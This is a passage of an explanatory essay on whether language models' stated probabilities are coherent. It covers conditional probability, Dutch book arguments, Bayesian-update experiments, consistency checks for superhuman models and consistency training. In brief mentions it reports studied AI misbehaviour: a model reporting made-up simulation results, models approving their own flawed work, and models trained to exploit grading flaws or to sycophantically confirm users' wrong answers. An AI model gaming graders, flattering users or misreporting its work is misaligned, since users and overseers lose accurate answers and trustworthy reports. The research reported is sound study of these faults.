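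- **The ratio of two credences.** Dividing her credence in "cut and recession" by her credence in a cut gives 0.12/0.20, or 0.60. This is the textbook definition of conditional probability.
- **The price of a called-off bet.** She bets on a recession and gets her money back if the bank doesn't cut. If she values every pound equally, 60 pence is a fair price for a £1 payout. If a pound would be worth twice as much to her in a recession, when she might be out of work, the fair price is 75 pence, because 0.6 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.4 × 0.75.
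- **The credence after learning of the cut.** She will hear the news in some particular way. If the bank announces the cut after an emergency meeting on a Sunday night, she learns that the bank is alarmed as well as that it has cut, and she might move to 0.70.
- **The forecast if someone brought the cut about.** If the government ordered the bank to cut whatever the state of the economy, the cut would no longer be a sign of weakness. The probability of a recession would then be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.30.

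If she also gives a recession a probability of 0.25 without a cut, her overall credence in a recession is 0.32. She should therefore nearly double that credence, to 0.60, if she learns of a cut, even though forcing the bank to cut would slightly reduce the risk. A finance minister who mistook 0.60 for the probability of a recession under a forced cut would reject a policy that helps.

Ordinary English doesn't mark the difference. The answer to "How likely is a recession if the central bank cuts rates sharply?" could be 0.60 or 0.30, depending on how the question is read. A model might answer 0.20 for the cut, 0.12 for "cut and recession", and 0.30 for this question. The first and third answers multiply to 0.06 instead of 0.12, so the model fails the check, even though each answer is correct on one reading.

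Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found two models making the opposite mistake. The prompt contained records of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct answer is 0.605, but DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept most of their capacity (132 out of 196). This is too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older line, which lasted longer under slow charging than those from the newer line. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275. In separate prompts, both models had correctly given every number needed to work out the right answer. These were the only two clear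 failures in 70 comparisons across seven models.

### Three rules with one set of numbers

In the usual notation, P(recession | cut) is the probability of a recession given a cut, in the first of the four senses. Three rules connect it to the analyst's other credences. The product rule gives the probability that both events happen:

P(cut and recession) = P(cut) × P(recession | cut) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

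The law of total probability adds up the ways in which a recession could come about:

P(recession) = P(cut) × P(recession | cut) + P(no cut) × P(recession | no cut) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32

Bayes' rule reverses the condition. Someone who learns only that there was a recession can work out how likely it is that the bank had cut rates:

P(cut | recession) = P(cut) × P(recession | cut) / P(recession) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

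Each rule gives a consistency check. The law of total probability requires the overall probability of a recession to lie between 0.25 and 0.60, however likely the bank is to cut. A model that gave those two conditional probabilities and then put the overall probability at 0.15 would be incoherent.

### Called-off bets and changes of mind

De Finetti used called-off bets to show that the price of a conditional bet should equal the ratio of two credences. Suppose the analyst values money in proportion to its amount and has betting quotients of 0.2 for a cut and 0.12 for "cut and recession". The called-off bet pays £1 if the bank cuts and a recession follows, and is refunded if the bank doesn't cut. Only a price of 60 pence, the ratio of 0.12 to 0.2, would protect her from a sure loss, but she prices the bet at 50 pence. A bookmaker buys it from her at that price. He also sells her a £1 ticket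 on "cut and recession" for 12 pence, and a ticket that pays 50 pence if there is no cut for 40 pence. If the bank cuts and a recession follows, she owes £1 and collects £1. If the bank doesn't cut, she refunds 50 pence and collects 50 pence. If it cuts and there is no recession, nobody owes anything. She has paid 52 pence and received 50, so she loses 2 pence in every case.

All of these bets take place today, so the argument doesn't settle what she should believe after the bank's announcement. The philosopher David Lewis found an argument that does, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Lewis concluded that she should update by conditioning, which means that if she learns P and nothing else, her new credence in Q should equal her previous credence in Q conditional on P.

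Suppose her conditional credence is 0.60, but she follows a rule that will take her only to 0.50 if the bank cuts. A bookmaker who knows her rule can do the following:

1. Today, he sells her the called-off bet on a recession for 60 pence.
2. Also today, he sells her a ticket that pays 10 pence if the bank cuts. Her credence in a cut is 0.2, so she pays 2 pence.
3. If the bank cuts, he buys the first bet back for 50 pence, which she now thinks is fair.

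If there is no cut, she gets her 60 pence back and loses the 2 pence she paid for the ticket. If there is a cut, she makes 8 pence on the ticket and loses 10 pence by selling the bet for less than she paid. She loses 2 pence either way. Talbott (2001) works through an example with the same result in cents.

The bookmaker needs to know in advance whether her credence will end up above or below 0.60. He cannot plan his bets against someone who has no settled policy and might end up at 0.50 or at 0.70, so *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* presents the result as one about people who update by a rule.

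The main objection is that a person's credences at different times may not have to agree. Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can also profit from two people who disagree. If a husband prices a bet at 50 pence and his wife prices it at 60, the bookmaker can buy it from him, sell it to her, and keep 10 pence. This doesn't make either of them irrational, so it is unclear why a similar loss should show that one person is irrational for having different credences on two different days. The argument also seems to count reasonable people as irrational. Someone who is sure what she had for breakfast today, and expects to be unsure in a year, is open to a similar series of bets, but it isn't irrational to expect to forget a breakfast.

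A defender can reply that the analyst's fault lies in the plan she already has today. She thinks 60 pence is the right price for the bet if the bank cuts, but she intends to sell it for 50 pence in that case. This is a good reply for people who follow a rule, but it doesn't apply to unplanned changes of mind. Philosophers still disagree about which arguments about bets over time are sound. Rachael Briggs proposed a test for this, and *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test's standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

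Language models' responses to new evidence are unusually easy to test. An experimenter can run the same model with and without a piece of evidence in the prompt, as many times as she likes, and work out the rule it follows even if its outputs never state that rule.

### Averaging over something hidden

Potash's main experiment, from October 2026, tested the law of total probability in cases where the model has to infer the condition from evidence. It was motivated by Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI would estimate the probabilities of statements without pursuing goals of its own. It could answer a question directly or average over several possible explanations of the data, and its training would penalise disagreement between these explanations' probabilities. Potash wanted to know whether existing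 models already give matching answers both ways.

In one item, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record. It doesn't reveal which kind of source the Vigoum Gazette is, so this is the hidden variable. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, which gives

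0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities, including the overall chance of closure, in a separate conversation, and then compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. To reduce confusion between possible readings of the conditional questions, Potash told the model to suppose that it had learned the fact "from a completely reliable check".

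Other items used different hidden variables, such as which of three faults a pump has, or whether one link in a chain of claims is true. Potash kept only items in which the hidden variable mattered, because otherwise a model could pass by giving the same answer to every version of the question. The probabilities of the target and of each hidden state had to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chance of the target had to differ between hidden states by at least 0.10 to 0.15. The chains of claims came from an existing dataset, with invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Many items had two wordings, one that stated every number and one that used words such as "usually".

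Potash measured the gap between the two answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgments conflict however the question is worded. To separate these two causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 for the same item average to zero, whereas gaps of +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4 average +0.3. The persistent gap in the table is the typical size of what remains after this averaging, corrected for the noise left in an average of three.

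| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
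| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The average gap was about 4.5 times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5 as for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap in log-odds, but most of GLM's came from sensitivity to wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it much more than it would reduce Gemini's. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent measure gives extra weight to large gaps, and DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but far off on a few. The intervals are wide because the persistent figures come from only 57 items.

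The models had little trouble with the calculation. On the pump and news items that stated every number, every model's average gap was 0.055 or less. The largest gaps came from chains of claims described in words, where Gemini's average was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. In these items, a model has to choose its own number for a word like "usually". If it takes the word to mean 80% in one conversation and 70% in another, its answers may be inconsistent even if it reasons perfectly in both.

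Less coherent answers were also less accurate. For every model, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with gaps below 0.1. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if a model gives 60% by one route and 40% by the other, at least one answer must be wrong by 10 points or more. Potash also calculated these correlations from raw gaps for a single wording. Those gaps include noise, so the correlations don't show that persistent incoherence in particular predicts error.

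A large gap between a model's direct and indirect answers suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which answer is faulty. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. Across all items, no model's indirect answers were closer more than half the time, so always replacing the direct answer with the indirect one would be a poor policy.

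### How far models move on new evidence

A simpler test of updating is whether confidence moves in the right direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of supporting text. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 85% to 94% with good evidence, as it should. With text taken from an unrelated question, it fell to 71%, although irrelevant text should make no difference. But these figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and it must have changed many of its answers, because its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. The drop in average confidence therefore doesn't show that its credence in any particular proposition fell.

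In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared the size of each update with the size implied by the model's own probabilities. They used the odds form of Bayes' rule, as with the two doctors. In one example, the model sees a speaker's remark about favourite authors. Suppose it gives "Jane Austen" twice the probability of "William Shakespeare" as the next words, and considers "I prefer reading social observers" three times as probable after the speaker has named Austen as after the speaker has named Shakespeare. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so that sentence should raise the odds on Austen from 2 to 6. If the odds rise only to 3, the model has updated in the right direction but not far enough.

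For each pair of options and piece of evidence, the researchers calculated

expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(new odds) − log(old odds)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across 6,460 cases. In the example, the expected update is log 3, or 1.10, and the observed one is log 1.5, or 0.41. The researchers rejected the average squared difference between the updates as their main measure because a model that gave every token the same probability would score perfectly on it. But a model that always moved 40% as far as it should would get a perfect correlation of 1, so the slope of the relationship matters as well.

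The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. The slopes reported for the smallest and largest models in each family were all between 0.29 and 0.49, so these models typically updated less than half as much as their own probabilities implied. Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The probability of a long phrase depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, and this noise in the expected updates would lower the slope. Slopes were also lower for more improbable phrases, which would fit this explanation.

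Imran and colleagues tested only models trained to continue text, with no further training as assistants, and all were much smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers measured the probabilities these models assigned to strings of text, not their credences in propositions. The result is good evidence that larger text predictors are more consistent in this sense, but we can infer little from it about the probabilities that a current chatbot states.

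Models' stated probabilities seem to be much more accurate when the models can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein, six possible experiments, and known probabilities for every result, so they could calculate the correct credences exactly. All five open models they tested strayed far from these credences after a few experiments when they answered without written reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the exact calculation did. In a harder version, which had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as necessary but reported made-up results. It did well once it could run code.

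Potash, in contrast, found no link between coherence and the length of a model's reasoning. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Both results can be true, because Filbry and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent.

Models may also update less well as a conversation gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games of incomplete information and found that models' updates became less Bayesian as play continued.

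Following Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance on the task.

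Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong in some way. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of infection and believes that a positive test is ten times as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones, when it is actually only twice as common. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's own numbers gives a 0.71 chance of infection after a positive test, but the correct probability is 0.33. If the model raised its estimate only to 0.40, it would be incoherent but much closer to the correct probability. Making it follow Bayes' rule without correcting its belief about the test would make its estimate less accurate.

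### Drift when a model reads its own answers

Today's credence should equal the average of the credences one might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The analyst expects to be at 0.60 if the bank cuts and at 0.25 if it doesn't, and the weighted average is her present 0.32. If it were 0.40, she would expect her credence to rise and would have no reason to wait before raising it.

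The same rule applies to a model that reads its own answers. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, picks an answer at random in those proportions, and then answers again with the first answer in view. If seeing "A" raises its probability for A to 0.7, seeing "B" should lower it to 0.45, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. If its probability for A were instead 0.8 after seeing "A" and 0.5 after seeing "B", the average would be 0.68, and the model would on average have become more confident in A without learning anything about the question.

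*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reported violations of this rule on artificial tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They told each model to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and calculated its probabilities for the options at every step. In their illustration with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when they first showed the model a few of its answers to the plain question, and also when they trained it to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

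Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their suggestion that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it fails to reach at once. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but its answers from long sequences were right only 50% of the time. Starting the sequence with five of its ordinary answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Without those five answers, the model settled into a stable state, but that state may have owed more to the unusual instruction to keep answering than to any prior opinion about the question. The researchers accept that removing the drift doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated.

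### Failure within one conversation and across several

Suppose a model writes in a single conversation that a cut has a probability of 0.20, that a recession has a probability of 0.60 given a cut, and that "cut and recession" has a probability of 0.16. Given the first two numbers, the third should be 0.12. The model had both in its context and failed to use them properly. But this doesn't show that it would be incoherent without the earlier questions. It might have answered 0.12 in a fresh conversation, and its earlier answers might have caused the error, much as Llama's repeated answers changed its probabilities.

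If the same three numbers come from three fresh conversations, no answer can have influenced another. The clash might still come from chance, wording, or a different reading of "given". If an experimenter rules these out, the clash shows that no single probability distribution fits the model's answers across conversations. Different experiences could explain why the husband and wife disagree, but they can't explain the clash here, because the model's training and the facts in the prompt were the same each time. Asking for the conditional probability directly gives 0.60, while dividing the model's other two answers gives 0.80. An analyst would need a reason to prefer one method before calling its result the model's credence.

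## Using consistency to evaluate models that outperform human judges

When two of a model's answers are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can say which one expresses the model's credence. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using this fact to evaluate models that perform a task better than any available human judge. For example, a grandmaster can't reliably correct the best chess programs' evaluations, but a beginner can see that a program has given the same position two different evaluations.

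### Proving an error without knowing the answer

One of their examples was Argentina's chances in the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The argument that it made a mistake has four steps:

1. A person can verify how the two questions relate. No team can win the World Cup without surviving the group stage.
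2. The correct answers must have a matching relation. Whatever the right probabilities were, the one for surviving the group stage was at least as high as the one for winning.
3. The model's answers don't have that relation.
4. Therefore, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

None of these steps requires knowing how well Argentina plays. Argentina will either win or not, and neither result would show that a 50% forecast was wrong. But no probability distribution allows both of the model's forecasts, and moving both to 45% would have improved their total Brier score however the tournament went.

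The argument fails if the correct answers don't have to obey the rule. One of Fluri and colleagues' rules was that the men's 100 metres world record can't get slower over time, but officials can annul a record, as they did with Ben Johnson's. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a trusted model predicts that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a reassuring forecast might have prevented it. Forecasts of a 90% and a 10% chance of failure could then each be right if people believed them. Fluri and colleagues accept that their method doesn't handle such cases.

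Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that a model's answers are correct. A forecaster who always says 50% passes most of the simpler checks and also satisfies Bayes' rule, because both sides of the equation come to 0.5 × 0.5. Similarly, a chess program that called every position a draw would never contradict itself.

A forecaster can be coherent, confident and wrong. Suppose a good forecaster predicts a set of knockout matches, and a second forecaster gives every combination of results the probability that she gives to the opposite combination. If she gives Argentina a 90% chance of beating Canada, he gives it 10%. His forecasts are coherent whenever hers are, so no test of logical consistency can distinguish them. If Argentina wins, her Brier score for the match is 0.01 and his is 0.81, where lower is better.

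### Chess, forecasts and court cases

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that already played far better than any human. It evaluates a position on a scale from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. They used four rules:

- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation.
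- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that the program considers best shouldn't change its evaluation of the game.
- **Forced moves:** playing the only legal move shouldn't change it either.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap positions, the evaluation should stay the same for whoever has the same pieces and the move.

The positions for the first rule were artificial, and the rest came from a database of games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

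| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Board transformations produced the most failures, partly because the researchers tried several versions of each board and recorded the largest difference. Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

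Letting the program search more reduced its failures only slowly. Eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, reducing failures by a factor of 100 would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

A deliberate search found large contradictions more often than random sampling did. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest contradictions so far. In its first run against a stronger setting of Leela, 0.09% of positions had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random positions, though it found fewer small differences than random sampling did. The 0% in the table is therefore weak evidence about positions chosen to cause failures. Finding no failures in 400,000 random positions suggests a failure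 rate below about 1 in 130,000, but only for positions drawn from the same database.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 1,220 versions of 380 forecasting questions. Some questions asked for predictions for each of five years between 2025 and 2040, such as a sports record or the number of people who would have climbed Everest. The table shows how often each model broke a consistency rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives GPT-4's results when the researchers instructed it to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

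| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase failures. Because GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues suggested that complicated checks might still reveal errors as models improve. But they also scored that rule more strictly. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of 0.04 counted as a large violation. A model that gave 0.5 to A, to B, and to A given B, but 0.6 to B given A, would fail, although changing one answer by 0.1 would make its answers coherent. On the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its negation could sum to 0.8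 or 1.2 and still pass.

In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to invented versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. This proves an error only if we assume that a worse record never counts in favour of bail, a legal principle that doesn't follow from logic alone.

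A smaller model judged whether each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a random fact changed the model's decision only when its probability of a violation had been close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" decisions, but only 7% of its "violation" decisions.

These results are for models from 2023. In Potash's test of the law of total probability, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, so large contradictions have become harder to find with ordinary questions. This makes deliberate searches, like the one for chess positions, more important.

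### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

When a model's answers contradict each other, it follows deductively that at least one is wrong. Using consistency to choose between two models whose answers nobody can check requires the inductive claim that more consistent models are usually more accurate.

Some evidence links consistency to better performance. The chess engine Leela became more consistent when it searched further, which also makes it play better. Coherence correlated with accuracy across forecasters in the experiments by Paleka and colleagues and by Andrews and Sarkar, though better models may be better at both. Potash's comparison of answers from the same model rules out differences in general ability as the explanation, but part of the link it found follows from arithmetic.

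Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite pattern with a different kind of consistency. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something and then judge it. For instance, a model might write an example of a medical concept and then say whether the example was valid. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in medical answers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. Going from chance-level to perfect agreement was associated with about three times the odds of repeating a mistake.

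This association comes from differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The result also depended heavily on one test, in which a model judged an answer it had given with incomplete reasoning. A model that readily approves its own work can look consistent on such a test while missing its own omissions, and Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that they couldn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model with that tendency would fail a negation check, because it would give high probabilities to both an event and its opposite. The finding is therefore a good reason not to trust a model's review of its own work, but it is weaker evidence about checks on probabilities.

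Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou built a test called CoherenceBench and found that widely used measures of a model's confidence systematically violated the conditions for coherent beliefs despite appearing well calibrated.

If incoherence were a major cause of inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts much more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested this by moving a set of forecasts to the nearest values that satisfied the rules of probability. This barely improved the Brier score, and asking a language model to revise the forecasts until they satisfied the rules made the score about 4% worse.

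The earlier example, with forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, shows why the first method achieved so little. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. Switching to it lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. The guaranteed gain is the squared distance between the old and new forecasts, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Most of a forecaster's error comes from not knowing what will happen, and making the forecasts agree doesn't change that.

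Better forecasting may improve coherence more than coherence improves forecasting. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of events it had forecast. The model became less open to arbitrage even though its training hadn't rewarded coherence. Coherence seems to be a useful sign of accuracy when developers haven't trained for it directly, but training for it seems to be a weak way to make a model more accurate.

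### Penalties for irrational answers

The economist Isaiah Andrews, who co-wrote *Dutch Books for Language Models*, proposes that kind of direct training, alongside other methods. The proposal uses representation theorems like Ramsey's, except that their conditions hold exactly when some set of beliefs or values could explain an agent's behaviour. Each theorem yields a penalty that is zero when such an explanation exists and grows as the behaviour gets further from having one. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing the right answers.

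For stated probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured. The second penalty concerns spending. Suppose a shopper has £10 a day for apples and bread:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £8 |

On Monday she could have afforded Tuesday's basket with £2 to spare, so she seems to prefer Monday's. Her choice on Tuesday suggests the reverse. If she prefers more food to less, no stable preferences could explain both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some set of values could explain a set of purchases exactly when the purchases contain no such contradictions, including longer chains of them. Here the contradiction disappears if we count only baskets costing less than £8, or 80% of her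 budget, as affordable, so the penalty is 0.2.

The third penalty tests beliefs and values together. Suppose the shopper spends £10 on tickets that pay £1 each, some if it rains and others if it stays dry. On one occasion, rain tickets cost 60p and dry tickets 40p, and she buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. If she doesn't like risk for its own sake, she would buy more of the expensive tickets than the cheaper ones only if her credence in rain was at least 0.6. On another occasion, with the same information about the weather, the prices are reversed and she buys 7 rain tickets and 12 dry ones. Her credence in rain must then be at most 0.4. No single credence fits both purchases, however cautious she is. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a general version of this test in 2015. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied it to a language model.

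Unlike a list of separate checks, these tests are complete. If a model passes one, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it is irrational by that standard. Its answers to new questions still could, and the beliefs and values that explain its behaviour might be terrible. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 already passed simple spending tests almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that its values were always good. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties as a supplement to other kinds of training, and reports no experiments with them.

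### What consistency training has achieved

Standard training scores one response at a time, so it can't directly penalize conflicting answers in two conversations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this limitation is a shared cause of several faults, such as changing an answer to please a user. They propose scoring groups of related responses together and adding the weighted score to the usual training objective.

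*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how learning to predict text can produce incoherence. Suppose half the writers in a collection say that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and the other half deny it. The first group writes formally 80% of the time, and the second group 20% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text would give "The Nile is longer" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Style helps predict which group wrote a text, but a user's style has no bearing on which river is longer. A trader could buy a bet that pays £1 if the Nile is longer for 20p in an informal conversation, sell it for 80p in a formal one, and keep 60p. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the predictor has already learned the correct pattern.

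Dragonevskiy then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, against a simulated bookmaker. The model answered questions about facts such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and Dragonevskiy took the probability it assigned to "yes" as its credence. The bookmaker looked for bets that would guarantee it a profit, either on a statement and its negation or on the same statement in Russian and English. Training penalized the model for any guaranteed profit the bookmaker found.

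In the first experiment, the bookmaker's profit on negation fell almost to zero, but by the end of two of the four runs the model's answers no longer tracked the truth. Further tests showed that a coherent model could fail this way either by giving everything a probability near 0.5 or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

Dragonevskiy therefore added a penalty based on the Brier score for statements whose truth was known. The table gives the profit per unit staked on questions that weren't in the training data.

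| Training | Profit on negation (median) | Profit between languages (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier penalty and bookmaker | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The last two rows show that the bookmaker produced the improvement between languages, while the Brier penalty produced part of the improvement on negation. Accuracy on new facts was 85% with the full method and 83% with correct answers only, so coherence did not clearly reduce accuracy and improved it little, if at all. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The method was less reliable for a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed, though none did in a small follow-up with different settings.

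Consistency training can also make a model's descriptions of itself more accurate. In one *Self-CTRL* experiment, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins. The model could produce heads at roughly the right rate for a coin but could not state that rate. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own simulated tosses. On coins left out of this training, a measure of fit rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

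A second experiment tested both ways of removing a mismatch between the rules a model stated and its responses to harmful requests. Changing the stated rules to fit the behaviour raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour to fit the rules lowered the failure rate on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. The first change makes a model easier to predict but no safer, so developers have to decide whether to change the rules or the behaviour.

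### When training makes errors consistent

Much consistency training uses a model's own answers as its targets, so it can reinforce an error that the model makes reliably. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in how tasks were graded, some had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice, and some were sycophantic and would confirm a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training, such as training the model on whichever of its answers it was most confident in.

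The training reduced the exploitation of grading flaws in 63% of runs and broad harmfulness in 72%. It reduced sycophancy in only 25%, and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani think the results differed because some faults were more stable than others. A model can exploit a test in many ways, so its attempts vary, whereas agreeing with the user is the same simple strategy every time. But part of the improvement did not come from consistency, since training a model on a single answer of its own to each question also tended to reduce exploitation and harmfulness.

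These models were artificial, and sycophancy barely increased in versions of Llama that had already had ordinary assistant training. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with one of the same methods, which worked because their models usually answered honestly when the user expressed no opinion. The effect of consistency training depends on what the model usually does beforehand.

Training models to pass consistency checks can also make a pass weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose 80% of accurate models pass a set of checks, but only 20% of inaccurate ones do. Someone who gives a model a 50% chance of being accurate should raise that to 80% when it passes. If developers then train both kinds of model until 99% of each pass, the probability should stay at 50% after a pass. A failed check would still prove an error, but failures would be much rarer, and the remaining errors would be consistent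 with one another.

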